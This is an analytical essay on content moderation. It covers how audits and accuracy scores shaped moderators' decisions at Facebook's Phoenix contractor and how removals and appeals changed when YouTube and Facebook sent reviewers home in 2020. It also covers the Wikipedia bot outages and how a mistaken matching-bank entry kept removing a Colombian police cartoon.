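Moderators at Facebook's contract site in Phoenix, Arizona, had trouble working out which rules were in force. The outsourcing firm Cognizant employed about 1,000 moderators there. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), published by the technology site The Verge, draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees. All had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Newton gave them pseudonyms.

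When Facebook heard about the interviews, it invited him to visit. Five volunteers told him, with the head of the site in the room, that they felt safe and supported. A spokeswoman said the other accounts did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. She may be right about morale, but neither group of interviewees can settle that question. The procedures are easier to establish because moderators described them in detail and several people reported the same problems.

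Moderators' main source of guidance was Facebook's community standards, which had a public version and a longer internal one. A 15,000-word document called "Known Questions" covered difficult cases, and moderators had to consult it daily until Facebook merged it into the internal standards in 2018. During breaking news, moderators also tried to agree among themselves whether, for example, an image of a shooting was graphic enough to delete. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor to correct it.

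The fourth source was Workplace, the version of Facebook that the company sold to businesses. Official rule changes usually came every other Wednesday, but smaller instructions appeared almost daily, often as Workplace posts. Workplace ranked posts by engagement instead of date, so an old instruction could appear above the one that replaced it. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and a few hours later told them to leave it up, and moderators followed whichever post they saw. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because of an outdated post at the top of the feed.

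Clear written rules could also produce odd results. A moderator called Miguel had to leave up "Autistic people should be sterilized" because autism was not a protected characteristic under the policy. He would have had to remove "Men should be sterilized" because gender was protected. In January 2019 Facebook told moderators to make allowances for recent break-ups, so a user who had just broken up with a boyfriend could say "I hate all men", which otherwise remained a violation. Moderators cannot reach these answers by asking which post is more harmful, so they rely heavily on remembering the rules and knowing the latest update.

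When Facebook's rules did not cover a case, moderators could in principle escalate it to the company. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged this, apparently to avoid annoying the client. Managers then made their own rules. Facebook's standards did not explicitly cover erotic choking, for example, so a team leader decided that images of it could stay unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators at one site could all apply such a rule the same way while moderators elsewhere did something different.

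### How an accuracy score works

Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy before every other measure. Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of them at random, and another Cognizant employee, who earned a dollar an hour more than he did, audited them. Full-time Facebook staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions. The accuracy target was 95%, and a moderator who fell below it could lose the job. The site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s overall and stood at about 92% when Newton's article appeared.

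Miguel thought the score was "fake" because he would still get the point if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin. The score also penalizes a moderator who is right when the auditor is wrong.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 decisions by each of two moderators. Ninety posts are easy, and both moderators get them right. The other ten are jokes worded as threats. The policy team meant to allow such jokes, but the auditor reads the rule literally and would remove them all. One moderator allows the jokes, as the policy team intended, while the other now removes them after being marked wrong for allowing jokes before.

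| | Follows the policy team | Follows the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy posts decided correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Jokes left up | 10 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 100 | 90 |
| Decisions that match the auditor | 90 | 100 |
| Accuracy score | 90% | 100% |

The moderator who made no mistakes has missed the 95% target, and the one who made ten has a perfect score.

Even when nobody is sure what a rule means, moderators can improve their scores by guessing what the auditor would decide. If the auditor would remove a post with probability *p*, and only the decision to keep or remove it counts, then removing the post matches the auditor with probability *p* and leaving it up matches with probability 1 − *p*. Removal therefore gives the moderator the best expected score whenever *p* is above one half. The probability that removal is correct does not affect this, so a moderator who is 80% sure that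 a post is harmless still gets a better expected score by removing it if the auditor would probably remove it.

In Phoenix, moderators also had to choose a reason for each removal, and choosing one the auditor disagreed with counted as an error. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the auditor would remove an insulting post, but the auditor is equally likely to call it bullying or hate speech. Removing the post for either reason then has a 30% chance of matching the auditor's decision. Leaving it up has a 40% chance, so that is the safest choice for the moderator's score even though the auditor would probably remove the post.

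Facebook's checks on the auditors limited the problem. Staff who knew what the policy team intended could catch an auditor who misread a rule and make the score more accurate. But they reviewed only some of the auditors' decisions, and a moderator could lose points before they caught a mistake.

Scores depended partly on luck because the samples were small. In a sample of 55 decisions, a moderator with two disagreements scores 96.4% and meets the 95% target, while one with three scores 94.5% and misses it. If each week is scored separately, a moderator whose decisions auditors would support 97% of the time misses the target in about 23% of weeks, and one whose decisions they would support 92% of the time meets it in about 17%. Averaging scores over several months would distinguish these two moderators much better, but moderators said that a few errors in a week could put their jobs at risk.

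Because so much depended on a few disagreements, moderators had good reason to appeal every error. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back". Cognizant had recently made this harder by requiring a subject matter expert, a slightly better-paid contractor, to approve the appeal first. Officially, moderators could not lobby auditors in person, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One of them, called Randy, said that five or six times in a year, moderators waited for him at his car and threatened to beat him up if he did not change a decision. He began bringing a concealed gun to work. Cognizant said it would investigate the safety problems and that bringing a gun broke its rules.

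### When software checks the moderator

More recent accounts describe what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. GIZ's report draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three meetings with workers, unions, researchers and others. It describes tools that track speed, accuracy, breaks and mouse activity, and says that poor results lead to warnings or removal. One interviewee mentioned a limit of 50 seconds per task, and a participant in one meeting said that workers could not make a single mistake. These are mostly second-hand descriptions of several companies, so they show the range of current practice better than what is typical.

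Replacing a supervisor with software can remove the person who might make an exception. One expert knew of a worker under strain who had persuaded a supervisor to reduce their workload. Another had heard of a moderation operation that was moving from human supervision to more automation, where a worker might have nobody to ask.

Automated quality checks also mean that moderators have to anticipate the software's assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) collected pseudonymous accounts from workers in Kenya. Vivian, who had worked for a large American outsourcing firm, said that disagreeing with an automated assessment could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Aman, an Ethiopian moderator from Tigray, said that during the war there the software flagged posts in which hate speech was hard to tell from news reporting, which lowered moderators'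 performance ratings and cost them bonuses.

A moderator in this position was hired to notice the software's mistakes but loses money for doing so, and therefore does best by learning to match the software's decisions. If engineers then use the moderator's decisions to evaluate or retrain similar software, the results may look excellent because the moderator and the software agree. It is unclear how often the automated assessments overrule moderators, because AlgorithmWatch does not give the number of people it surveyed and the accounts do not explain how the assessments work.

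### Repeated exposure to false claims

Some moderators in Phoenix had started to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. One former employee no longer thought that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were terrorism, and an auditor walked the floor telling people that the Earth was flat. These beliefs may have spread through conversation, or the people who held them may already have been inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Repetition could also have contributed, since people tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect).

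Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether the illusory truth effect occurs in professional moderators. They recruited moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, mostly in India and the Philippines. In the first experiment, 199 people rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, the original 16 and 32 new ones. Accuracy here means whether a headline is true, not a moderator's accuracy score.

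The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The researchers' summary describes this as a 7.1% rise in belief after exposure to false claims, but that is the relative increase. The difference is 3.2 percentage points and covers true and false headlines together. On the six-point scale, repetition raised ratings by 0.10 points, with a similar effect on true and false headlines. Moderators could still tell the two apart, rating true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones.

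Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy, first on about 2,200 members of the public in the two countries and then on 239 other TaskUs moderators. When participants first saw the headlines, some rated how accurate they were and others rated how interesting they were. Among moderators who rated interest, repeated false headlines scored 0.09 points higher than new false ones. Asking about accuracy at the start removed this effect, though the estimate of the reduction is imprecise (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28 points). Another 50 moderators dropped out of the second TaskUs experiment, and the researchers do not know which group they were in. Still, asking about accuracy first also worked in the much larger public samples.

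The results support a small effect after a single exposure in one sitting. They don't explain how someone comes to doubt the Holocaust, and because participants rated headlines, they don't show whether moderation decisions got worse. At work, moderators may see the same claim hundreds of times, which could make the effect larger. Their daily practice in judging content might have protected them, but apparently didn't when the task was to rate interest. Several of the researchers worked for TaskUs and one for Google. Both companies have an interest in a cheap remedy, though the team registered its analysis plans in advance and published its data.

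Asking moderators whether a particular claim is true probably works better than a general warning to be careful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which pools earlier experiments, found no significant difference when researchers warned participants that some information might be false. Cues about whether a particular statement was true did make a difference. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators to judge whether a post is true. At 1,500 items a shift, a five-second question on every twentieth item would take a little over six minutes, which is feasible only if the employer lowers the quota to match.

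### Testing the case for quotas and audits

Facebook had reasons for insisting on uniform decisions. United Nations investigators had criticized it for helping spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and other critics pointed to a moderator who had removed an excerpt from the US Declaration of Independence. By 2018 its moderators worked at more than 20 sites in over 50 languages. Users of such a system reasonably expect the same decision whichever moderator handles the case. The professionals in Blackwell's workshops also considered consistency part of good moderation, though they wanted decisions to take account of context as well.

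Audits help keep moderation consistent. Consistency required Miguel to apply rules that made no sense to him, which was frustrating. A moderator who has come to believe a conspiracy theory still has a reason to remove posts promoting it, because an auditor may check, though this safeguard is weaker if the auditor believes the theory too.

The economic argument for quotas is simple. The stricter threshold in the earlier example needed 400 reviewers, but would need only 107 if each made 1,500 decisions a day. A platform that kept all 400 could review nearly four times as many posts and might find more violations, even if their decisions were somewhat less accurate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly accuracy falls as reviewers speed up. None of these studies measured that or compared a site before and after a change in its quota.

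Audits like those in Phoenix would miss many of these shortcuts. When a moderator skips a post, there is no decision to sample. An auditor who has the same instruction about highlighted words will agree with every mechanical deletion. Rules that drop off a moderator's short list may hardly appear in the sample. If a rule applies to ten of the 1,500 posts that a moderator reviews in a week and the auditor checks 55, the sample will contain none of the ten in about 69% of weeks.

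Audits of this kind therefore tend to catch a moderator who differs from everyone else but miss mistakes that moderators and auditors share. A site could score highly because its staff understand the policy, or because they all learned the same invented rule about choking.

Published figures can have the same weakness. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the European Union requires platforms' transparency reports to include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals and explain how the platforms calculated them. The explanation matters because a platform might treat its reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. If those reviewers delete whatever the software highlights, the software will look almost perfect.

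A better audit would include test posts for which the policy team had decided the correct answer and the reason for it. The auditor would also review some posts without seeing the software's highlights or the moderator's decision, and check extra cases under rarely used rules. This would cost more than auditing a random sample, and the policy team can be wrong too. But it would distinguish moderators who disagreed with a colleague from those who misapplied the policy, and give moderators less reason to study their auditor's habits.

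Chatterjee and colleagues also propose software changes: rulebooks that moderators can consult quickly, separate queues for different violations, and the same number of steps for every action. The last change is probably the cheapest, and a platform could try it without changing the quota. If moderators started reducing the visibility of more posts once it took two steps instead of four, the platform would know that the extra steps had influenced their decisions.

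## What happened when reviewers were sent home in spring 2020

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic forced several companies to reduce their reliance on human reviewers within days. Facebook sent its reviewers home, YouTube cut staffing at some of its sites, and both used software to decide more cases without human review. Both kept publishing quarterly statistics, so outsiders can compare moderation before and after for evidence of what reviewers contribute. The comparison is messy because the companies changed other things at the same time.

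### Why reviewers could not take the work home

On 12 March The Intercept (2020) reported that Facebook contractors were complaining about having to come in. An employee of the outsourcing firm Accenture said that their whole team of more than 20 had to stay in the office. Facebook replied that reviewers had to do some of the work there for "safety, privacy and legal reasons". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, wrote that the company's privacy commitments generally ruled out home review, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, also said in August that graphic material is very hard to review at home with other people around, and that the company wanted reviewers to see it in a more controlled setting (Facebook's *Press Call Transcript*, 2020).

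Facebook (2020) announced on 16 March that it would send all contract reviewers home on full pay. Three days later it said that some contractors would review from home and that full-time employees would take over some of the work on sensitive subjects such as child safety and suicide. Software would remove more posts and disable more accounts by itself, and reviewers would never get to some users' reports. Facebook also sped up an existing plan to rank everything awaiting review by severity, whether a user had reported it or software had found it.

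YouTube's software normally removed spam and copies of banned videos automatically and sent other suspected violations to reviewers, who confirmed or cleared them. In March 2020, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some of those other videos without human review, so a reviewer no longer had to agree with the classifier before they were taken down.

YouTube tried to limit the damage to people who uploaded videos. A removal can bring a "strike" against a channel. The first strike blocks uploads for a week, and YouTube terminates a channel that gets three within 90 days. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that it stopped issuing strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke its rules. It also assigned more staff to appeals.

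Within days, Facebook users were complaining that genuine articles about the virus had disappeared. Stamos wondered whether machine learning was starting to go wrong with less human oversight, but he also thought the problem looked like an anti-spam rule. Such a rule can malfunction even when every reviewer is at work, so the timing alone does not show that the closures caused these removals.

### YouTube's removals and appeals

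YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first. The figures below come from Tubefilter (2020) and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, except for the exact 2020 appeal counts, which come from MyJoyOnline. The last three rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
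| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 109,000 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Reinstatements per 100 appeals | 22 | 25 | 49 |
| Reinstatements per 100 removals | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The number of first-quarter removals is somewhat uncertain. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, and YouTube's statement that removals "more than" doubled fits that figure better than 6.1 million. Using the lower figure would barely change the rates. The first quarter also includes two weeks of the new arrangements, so the last quarter of 2019 is a cleaner baseline.

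The fifth row covers only the removals that people appealed, fewer than 3% of YouTube's total. These were probably wrong more often than the rest, because someone whose harmless video has disappeared is more likely to appeal than someone who knowingly broke a rule. The row therefore doesn't show that half of all removals were wrong.

The last row has the opposite fault because it counts every removal that nobody appealed as correct, although some owners will have given up or never returned to the site. If reviewers decided the appeals correctly, at least 1.4% of removals were wrongful, but the published figures don't provide a useful maximum. Even the minimum is slightly uncertain because, as The Verge Today notes, some owners of reinstated videos may have appealed in an earlier quarter.

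The true rate depends on who appeals. Let *s* be the share of appeals that succeed, and suppose the owner of a wrongly removed video is *k* times as likely to appeal as the owner of a correctly removed one. If reviewers decide appeals correctly, the share of removals that were wrong is

$$e = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

YouTube's rounded success rates of 25% and 50% are then compatible with very different error rates:

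| How much likelier a wronged owner is to appeal | Wrongful removals, Jan–Mar | Wrongful removals, Apr–Jun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 25% | 50% |
| 5 times | 6% | 17% |
| 20 times | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Nobody outside YouTube knows which row is closest to the truth. The change between quarters is more informative than the level in either quarter, because the odds that a removal was wrong tripled for any fixed *k*.

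Even that is probably too high, because *k* may not have stayed fixed. A channel owner facing a strike has reason to appeal even when unsure of winning. Without the strike, the owner may appeal only when sure, which raises the success rate of appeals even if the software is no less accurate. This could also explain why appeals per removal hardly rose, even though YouTube said more of its removals were mistaken.

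### Choosing which mistakes to make

With fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let its software "cast a wider net", knowing that the software would mistakenly remove some permitted videos. It could instead have limited enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online.

The company accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but might endanger minors. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, at 33.5% of the total, or about 3.8 million videos.

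The reasoning is that a missed violation in these categories can do far more harm than a wrongful removal. Suppose YouTube considered leaving up a video that endangers a child nine times as bad as taking down a harmless one. It should then remove any video with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule, even though about nine in ten of the videos just above that threshold would be harmless. Many of the extra wrongful removals therefore came from the choice of threshold, and would have occurred even if the classifier was working as well as before.

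By September YouTube was reversing the policy. Tubefilter reported that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers and that the machines could not be as precise as people. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), a blog post quoting the newspaper's article, says the review team numbered 10,000 and that the pandemic had put some of them "offline". YouTube had said in August it was sending returning reviewers where they would have the most impact.

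### Fewer removals on Instagram

At Facebook and Instagram, which the same company owns, enforcement fell sharply in some categories and rose in others. The table shows how many items the company acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning. The figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and two company reports by Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

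| Category | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
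| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Action against suicide and self-injury content on Instagram fell by 79%. On Facebook it fell by 46%, from 1.7 million items to 911,000. Rosen attributed these declines, and the decline in action against child exploitation content on Instagram, to the shortage of reviewers.

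Removals fell in these categories even though companies describe them as ones where software does much of the detecting. A reporter on the August press call asked why such extreme material would be harder to handle without people. Part of the answer was that it was difficult to review at home. Rosen also pointed out that automation repeats reviewers' decisions. If each decision leads the software to remove four copies, losing 100,000 decisions means 500,000 fewer removals. The software would have made 400,000 of those, and a company could truthfully describe them as automated.

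The counts do not show how serious the missed posts were. Reviewers gave priority to the most harmful material, such as live video and posts suggesting that someone was about to attempt suicide, so a 79% fall in items does not necessarily mean that 79% of the harm went unaddressed. The counts also do not show whether the most urgent cases still reached someone in time.

Removals of hate speech rose instead, because Facebook was expanding automation. It extended automated enforcement in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian early in the year, then in English, Spanish and Burmese. The proactive rate for hate speech rose from 89% to 95%. Some of the additional removals may have been mistakes, but Facebook had by then largely stopped hearing the appeals that might have revealed them.

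### Facebook without appeals

From March, people whose posts Facebook removed could register disagreement but not appeal, and the company warned that it probably would not look at the post again. Gizmodo reported that appeals fell to almost zero in every category.

Facebook still restored 533,000 items it had removed as terrorist content and 135,000 it had removed as organized hate, apparently without processing an appeal in either category. These restorations equal about 6% and 3% of the quarter's actions in the two categories, respectively. Rosen said that staff had looked at users' disagreements in aggregate to find problems and restored posts where appropriate. This method can find a faulty rule that affects thousands of people in the same way, but it is much less likely to help someone whose post the software misread for an unusual reason.

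Dividing reinstatements by appeals gives an alarming result for YouTube, which had kept a working appeals process, and no meaningful result for Facebook. A regulator who ranked the two companies by successful appeals would therefore penalize YouTube, even though it had added staff to hear appeals.

### When Wikipedia lost its bot

The reverse happened on the English-language Wikipedia in the first half of 2011, when the software failed and human editors remained. ClueBot NG, a program that scans new edits and reverts (undoes) those it classifies as vandalism, went down four times, for days to weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) compared these outages with normal operation.

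Without the bot, the median time to revert a bad edit almost doubled. People and other tools reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually caught up. *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, adds that the great majority of automated reverts happened within a minute and that no other tool took over this early work. Losing these fast reverts raises the median even if everyone else works at the same pace, so the doubling does not mean that individual editors slowed down.

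*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) attributes the recovery to the variety of Wikipedia's defences, which include automatic programs, people working with specialized tools, and ordinary editors using a web browser. Any of them can find and undo a bad edit, so this is the either-suffices principle with a very large number of human checkers.

The Wikipedia study has better evidence than the 2020 figures in some respects, because the bot failed four times rather than once and anyone can inspect the site's complete edit history. But Facebook users can only report a stranger's post, not delete it, and in spring 2020 there was often nobody to read the report. Editors can also fully repair an encyclopedia article a few hours late, whereas a post encouraging self-harm may already have reached a vulnerable person by then. Finally, vandalism that nobody noticed would not appear among the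 reverts, so "eventually" applies only to damage that someone found.

### Other explanations for the 2020 figures

Nobody outside Facebook knows how much human review it lost. When a reporter asked in August whether review capacity had fallen by half or by a third, Rosen had no exact numbers. He said that most reviewers were back online from home, though they could not review every kind of content there. Without knowing the size of the reduction, outsiders cannot estimate how many removals each lost reviewer would have produced.

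People also behaved differently in lockdown. In March Facebook described its growth in usage as unprecedented, and more posts generally mean more violations. Another reporter on the August call pointed out that French organizations had seen more hate speech during lockdown. Rosen insisted that automation had driven the increase in removals. He is probably right about most of the increase, given how quickly removals rose after the software changes. But Facebook's first published estimate of how common hate speech was covered only July to September, so there is no earlier figure to show whether hate speech itself had increased.

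Self-injury enforcement on Facebook had begun to fall before the closures. The company acted on 5 million items in the last quarter of 2019 and 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when the closures affected only the last two weeks. That drop was larger than the one that followed. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company also revised some of its self-injury figures for Facebook in February 2021. The Facebook figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of sending reviewers home.

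The evidence from Instagram is stronger because the change reversed. Self-injury enforcement fell by a million items when reviewers left and rose by a million as capacity recovered. A lasting shift in what people posted would not produce that pattern, although a temporary one might. Child exploitation enforcement on Instagram followed the same course. On Facebook, however, it rose throughout, so losing reviewers did not have the same effect on both platforms, even for the same rule. Facebook may have had a larger bank of known material to match against, or it may have protected that review queue better.

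The companies also chose what to count. YouTube's totals leave out age restrictions and videos it left up with sharing or comments disabled, so a shift from restriction to removal would look like stricter enforcement. YouTube warns in its guidance that comparisons between reports may not accurately reflect improvements over time.

With reviewers at home, YouTube and Facebook relied more on their software but were less able to measure what it missed, because measurement also depended on people. YouTube estimates prevalence by asking reviewers to judge a sample of videos, and it acknowledges that it could not review every sample in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April. Facebook could not calculate how common nudity and graphic violence were for the whole second quarter.

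### What reviewers and software each contributed

In ordinary times, according to YouTube, its reviewers cleared millions of videos each quarter that software had flagged first. In the second quarter of 2020, appeals restored 161,000 videos. YouTube did not publish how many videos the software removed that a reviewer would normally have cleared, but if it was just two million, appeals restored about 8% of them. Appeals would have to be far more common to replace a check before removal, because they require the owner to notice the removal, object and wait.

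Software mostly added speed and volume. People could do what ClueBot NG did, only later, and Facebook's hate speech figures show how quickly automated enforcement can grow when few reviewers are available. But Rosen told reporters that people had to keep measuring and tuning the systems as language and evasion tactics changed. One quarter was probably too short to show how much a classifier deteriorates without new labels. These results also come from the software of 2020, not the newer AI systems that Meta and TikTok have planned to replace reviewers with.

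In November 2020 moderators wrote in an open letter to Facebook that algorithms could not recognize satire, separate journalism from disinformation or respond quickly enough to self-harm and child abuse (Michigan Public, 2020). The signatories had an interest in showing that Facebook needed them, and their claims about satire and journalism cannot be checked against the company's statistics. Instagram's self-injury figures do support the claim about self-harm, at least for the amount of material found.

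The moderators wrote the letter because they felt Facebook was pressing them to return to the office. Facebook had begun bringing back a small number of volunteers in April to handle sensitive content. By August it had told employees they could work from home until July 2021. But the posts that software handled worst on its own were often graphic ones that people could not review at home, so contractors had to take the risk of going in. In October a worker at a moderation site in Austin, Texas, tested positive for the virus days after returning.

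## The Colombian police cartoon and the copying of one mistake

Facebook's software automatically copies reviewers' decisions, an ability the company partly lost when reviewers went home in 2020. This copying also spreads reviewers' mistakes. In Colombia, software removed copies of a political cartoon because of one mistaken entry in a matching bank, and it kept removing them while reviewers were restoring copies on appeal.

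### How the cartoon got into the bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police, but showed three officers kicking and beating a person who lay bleeding on the ground, with the motto "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). The comment stayed up for 16 months, until software removed it in January 2022. By then it had three views and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

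The software could find such an obscure comment because Meta can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads. The company keeps separate banks for different policies. The software can delete a matching post, cover it with a warning or protect it from removal. The cartoon was in a bank for criminal organizations, under the "Dangerous Individuals and Organizations" policy.

Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. But it also said that two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to a bank under this policy. Either a second person made the same mistake or the check did not work as Meta described it, and the Board did not establish which.

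Two reviewers are a strong safeguard only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, independently of the other, both will flag the same harmless image 0.04% of the time. But some images are easier to misread than others, and a fake police crest with a beating in the middle may be one of them. Suppose 1% of harmless images are so confusing that each reviewer gets them wrong half the time, and each gets 1.5% of the rest wrong. Each reviewer's error rate is still about 2%, but both are wrong together 0.27% of the time, nearly seven times as often. With a third reviewer, all three would still be wrong together 0.13% of the time.

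### Why 210 successful appeals did not correct the source

Of the people who had a copy of the cartoon removed, 215 appealed and 210 (98%) won. When a reviewer found no violation, Facebook restored only the copy under appeal. The cartoon's fingerprint stayed in the bank, so the software removed the next copy it matched, and that copy's owner had to file a separate appeal.

Someone therefore had to check the bank against the results of the appeals. Meta had an alert for banked images with many successful appeals, and it was active on this bank. Around the time the user's comment disappeared, the alert went to an engineering team. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the bank entry. Whether the cartoon broke a rule and belonged in the bank was a policy question, and the Board could not tell whether the engineers had alerted the people responsible for deciding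 it.

The evidence of a mistake was overwhelming long before the 210th successful appeal. Even if half of all appeals normally succeeded, ten in a row would succeed by chance only about once in a thousand times. Rechecking the image after its first ten appeals would have taken a reviewer a few minutes.

The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost their appeals. The reviewer dropped the finding about criminal organizations but decided that the cartoon broke the rule on violence and incitement, and Meta later admitted that this decision was wrong too. Users can go to the Board only if they still disagree with Meta after its own appeals process, so the 210 who won had no case to take there. If the reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, no user could have taken the cartoon to the Board, and the bank might have kept removing it.

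After the Board chose the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and reversed the strikes and account restrictions that came with the removals. It would not let the Board publish the number of copies, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If people had appealed as rarely as YouTube users did in spring 2020, the 215 appeals would imply about 7,400 removals. The real number may be much lower, since people are more likely to appeal when their post was harmless. The Board, which had seen the figure, called the removals "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size.

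### Same average, different risk

Facebook had told the Board in 2021 that it typically launches automated removal only when the software is at least as accurate as reviewers. This condition is sensible, but it concerns the average error rate, which copying does not change.

Take 1,000 copies of a harmless image and a 2% chance of a wrong decision. If reviewers judge each copy separately and err independently, the number of wrongful removals has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of

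$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4.$$

If a single decision governs all 1,000 copies, the mean is still 20, but the standard deviation is

$$1000 \times \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 140.$$

| | 1,000 separate decisions | One decision, copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wrongful removals | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | about 4 | 140 |
| Chance of no wrongful removals | practically zero | 98% |
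| Chance that all 1,000 are wrongful | practically zero | 2% |

If each copy is judged separately, about 20 of the 1,000 owners lose their picture and the cartoon stays in circulation. If one decision is applied to all the copies, there is a 2% chance that every copy is removed. This difference matters much more for a protest cartoon than for a holiday photo.

Real moderation usually falls somewhere between these extremes. If *n* decisions each have error probability *p*, and any two have correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the number of mistakes is

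$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from 4 to 15, and 0.1 raises it to 44. Reviewers behave a little like a matching bank when they have all learned the same misreading of a rule, as the moderators in Phoenix did when they followed a test for choking images that a team leader had invented.

Copying also changes how a company should audit. If a bank holds 1,000 images and each has 1,000 copies on the platform, the software removes a million posts. If 20 of the images are harmless, 20,000 of those removals are wrongful. An auditor who checks a random sample of 1,000 removals will find about 20 mistakes and estimate the error rate quite well. But if the auditor restores only the posts in the sample, about 19,980 harmless posts stay down. An auditor who traces each mistake back to the bank will find about 13 of the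 20 bad entries, and deleting those will restore nearly 13,000 posts. Checking each of the 1,000 banked images once takes the same number of decisions, and a perfect auditor would find all 20.

Random sampling is least reliable at catching a single new mistake. If only one of the 1,000 images is harmless, the sample will contain no copy of it about 37% of the time, and otherwise usually one or two, which look like ordinary slips. An auditor also learns little more from 50 copies of the same picture than from one. Auditors therefore need to sample bank entries as well as removals, starting with the entries that match the most posts.

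### What the Board asked for and what Meta changed

The Board made three recommendations. Meta's answers are in its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, and the last column of the table comes from its *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list the company updated in June 2026.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Status, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recheck banked images that draw many appeals and many successful ones | Agreed in part, bank by bank | Complete |
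| Limit the time between flagging a banked image for review and removing it from the bank | Agreed in part, with different limits for different banks | In progress |
| Publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy | Declined | No further action |

"Complete" here means that Meta has done what it agreed to, which was less than the Board asked. The Board wanted Meta to tell it which appeal rates trigger a recheck, and to confirm publicly that rechecks run on every bank that targets violations.

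Meta's most useful change is probably what it calls an "appeals circuit breaker". After a small number of successful appeals, and a reasonable ratio of successes to failures, the software stops acting on an image until someone has looked at it again. Unlike an alert, which someone has to read, the circuit breaker stops the removals even if the engineers are busy. In 2022 some banks had the feature and Meta expected more to adopt it. Staff could also move a harmless image into an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies.

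While automatic removal is paused, copies stay up. This matters little for a cartoon, but two or three mistaken decisions on appeal could put a video of child abuse back in circulation. Pausing removals for a bank of such videos should therefore require much stronger evidence. Meta is right that a single standard would not suit every bank.

Meta (2023) reported that by May 2023 some banks required at least three reviewers to agree on the violation before an image was added. In some policy areas, staff also checked successful appeals by hand to find images that did not belong in a bank. The company planned to automate this check so that images would be removed from the bank sooner after a successful appeal.

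Meta refused the third recommendation because, it said, matching is one part of a larger system and a later step may correct an early mistake, so error rates for individual banks could confuse people. But in the cartoon case, appeals restored 210 posts without correcting the bank. An error rate calculated after appeals would have counted those posts as successes. The overall precision figures that Meta has published since 2025 would not reveal this kind of mistake either, because a few thousand wrongful removals barely change an average over everything the company takes down.

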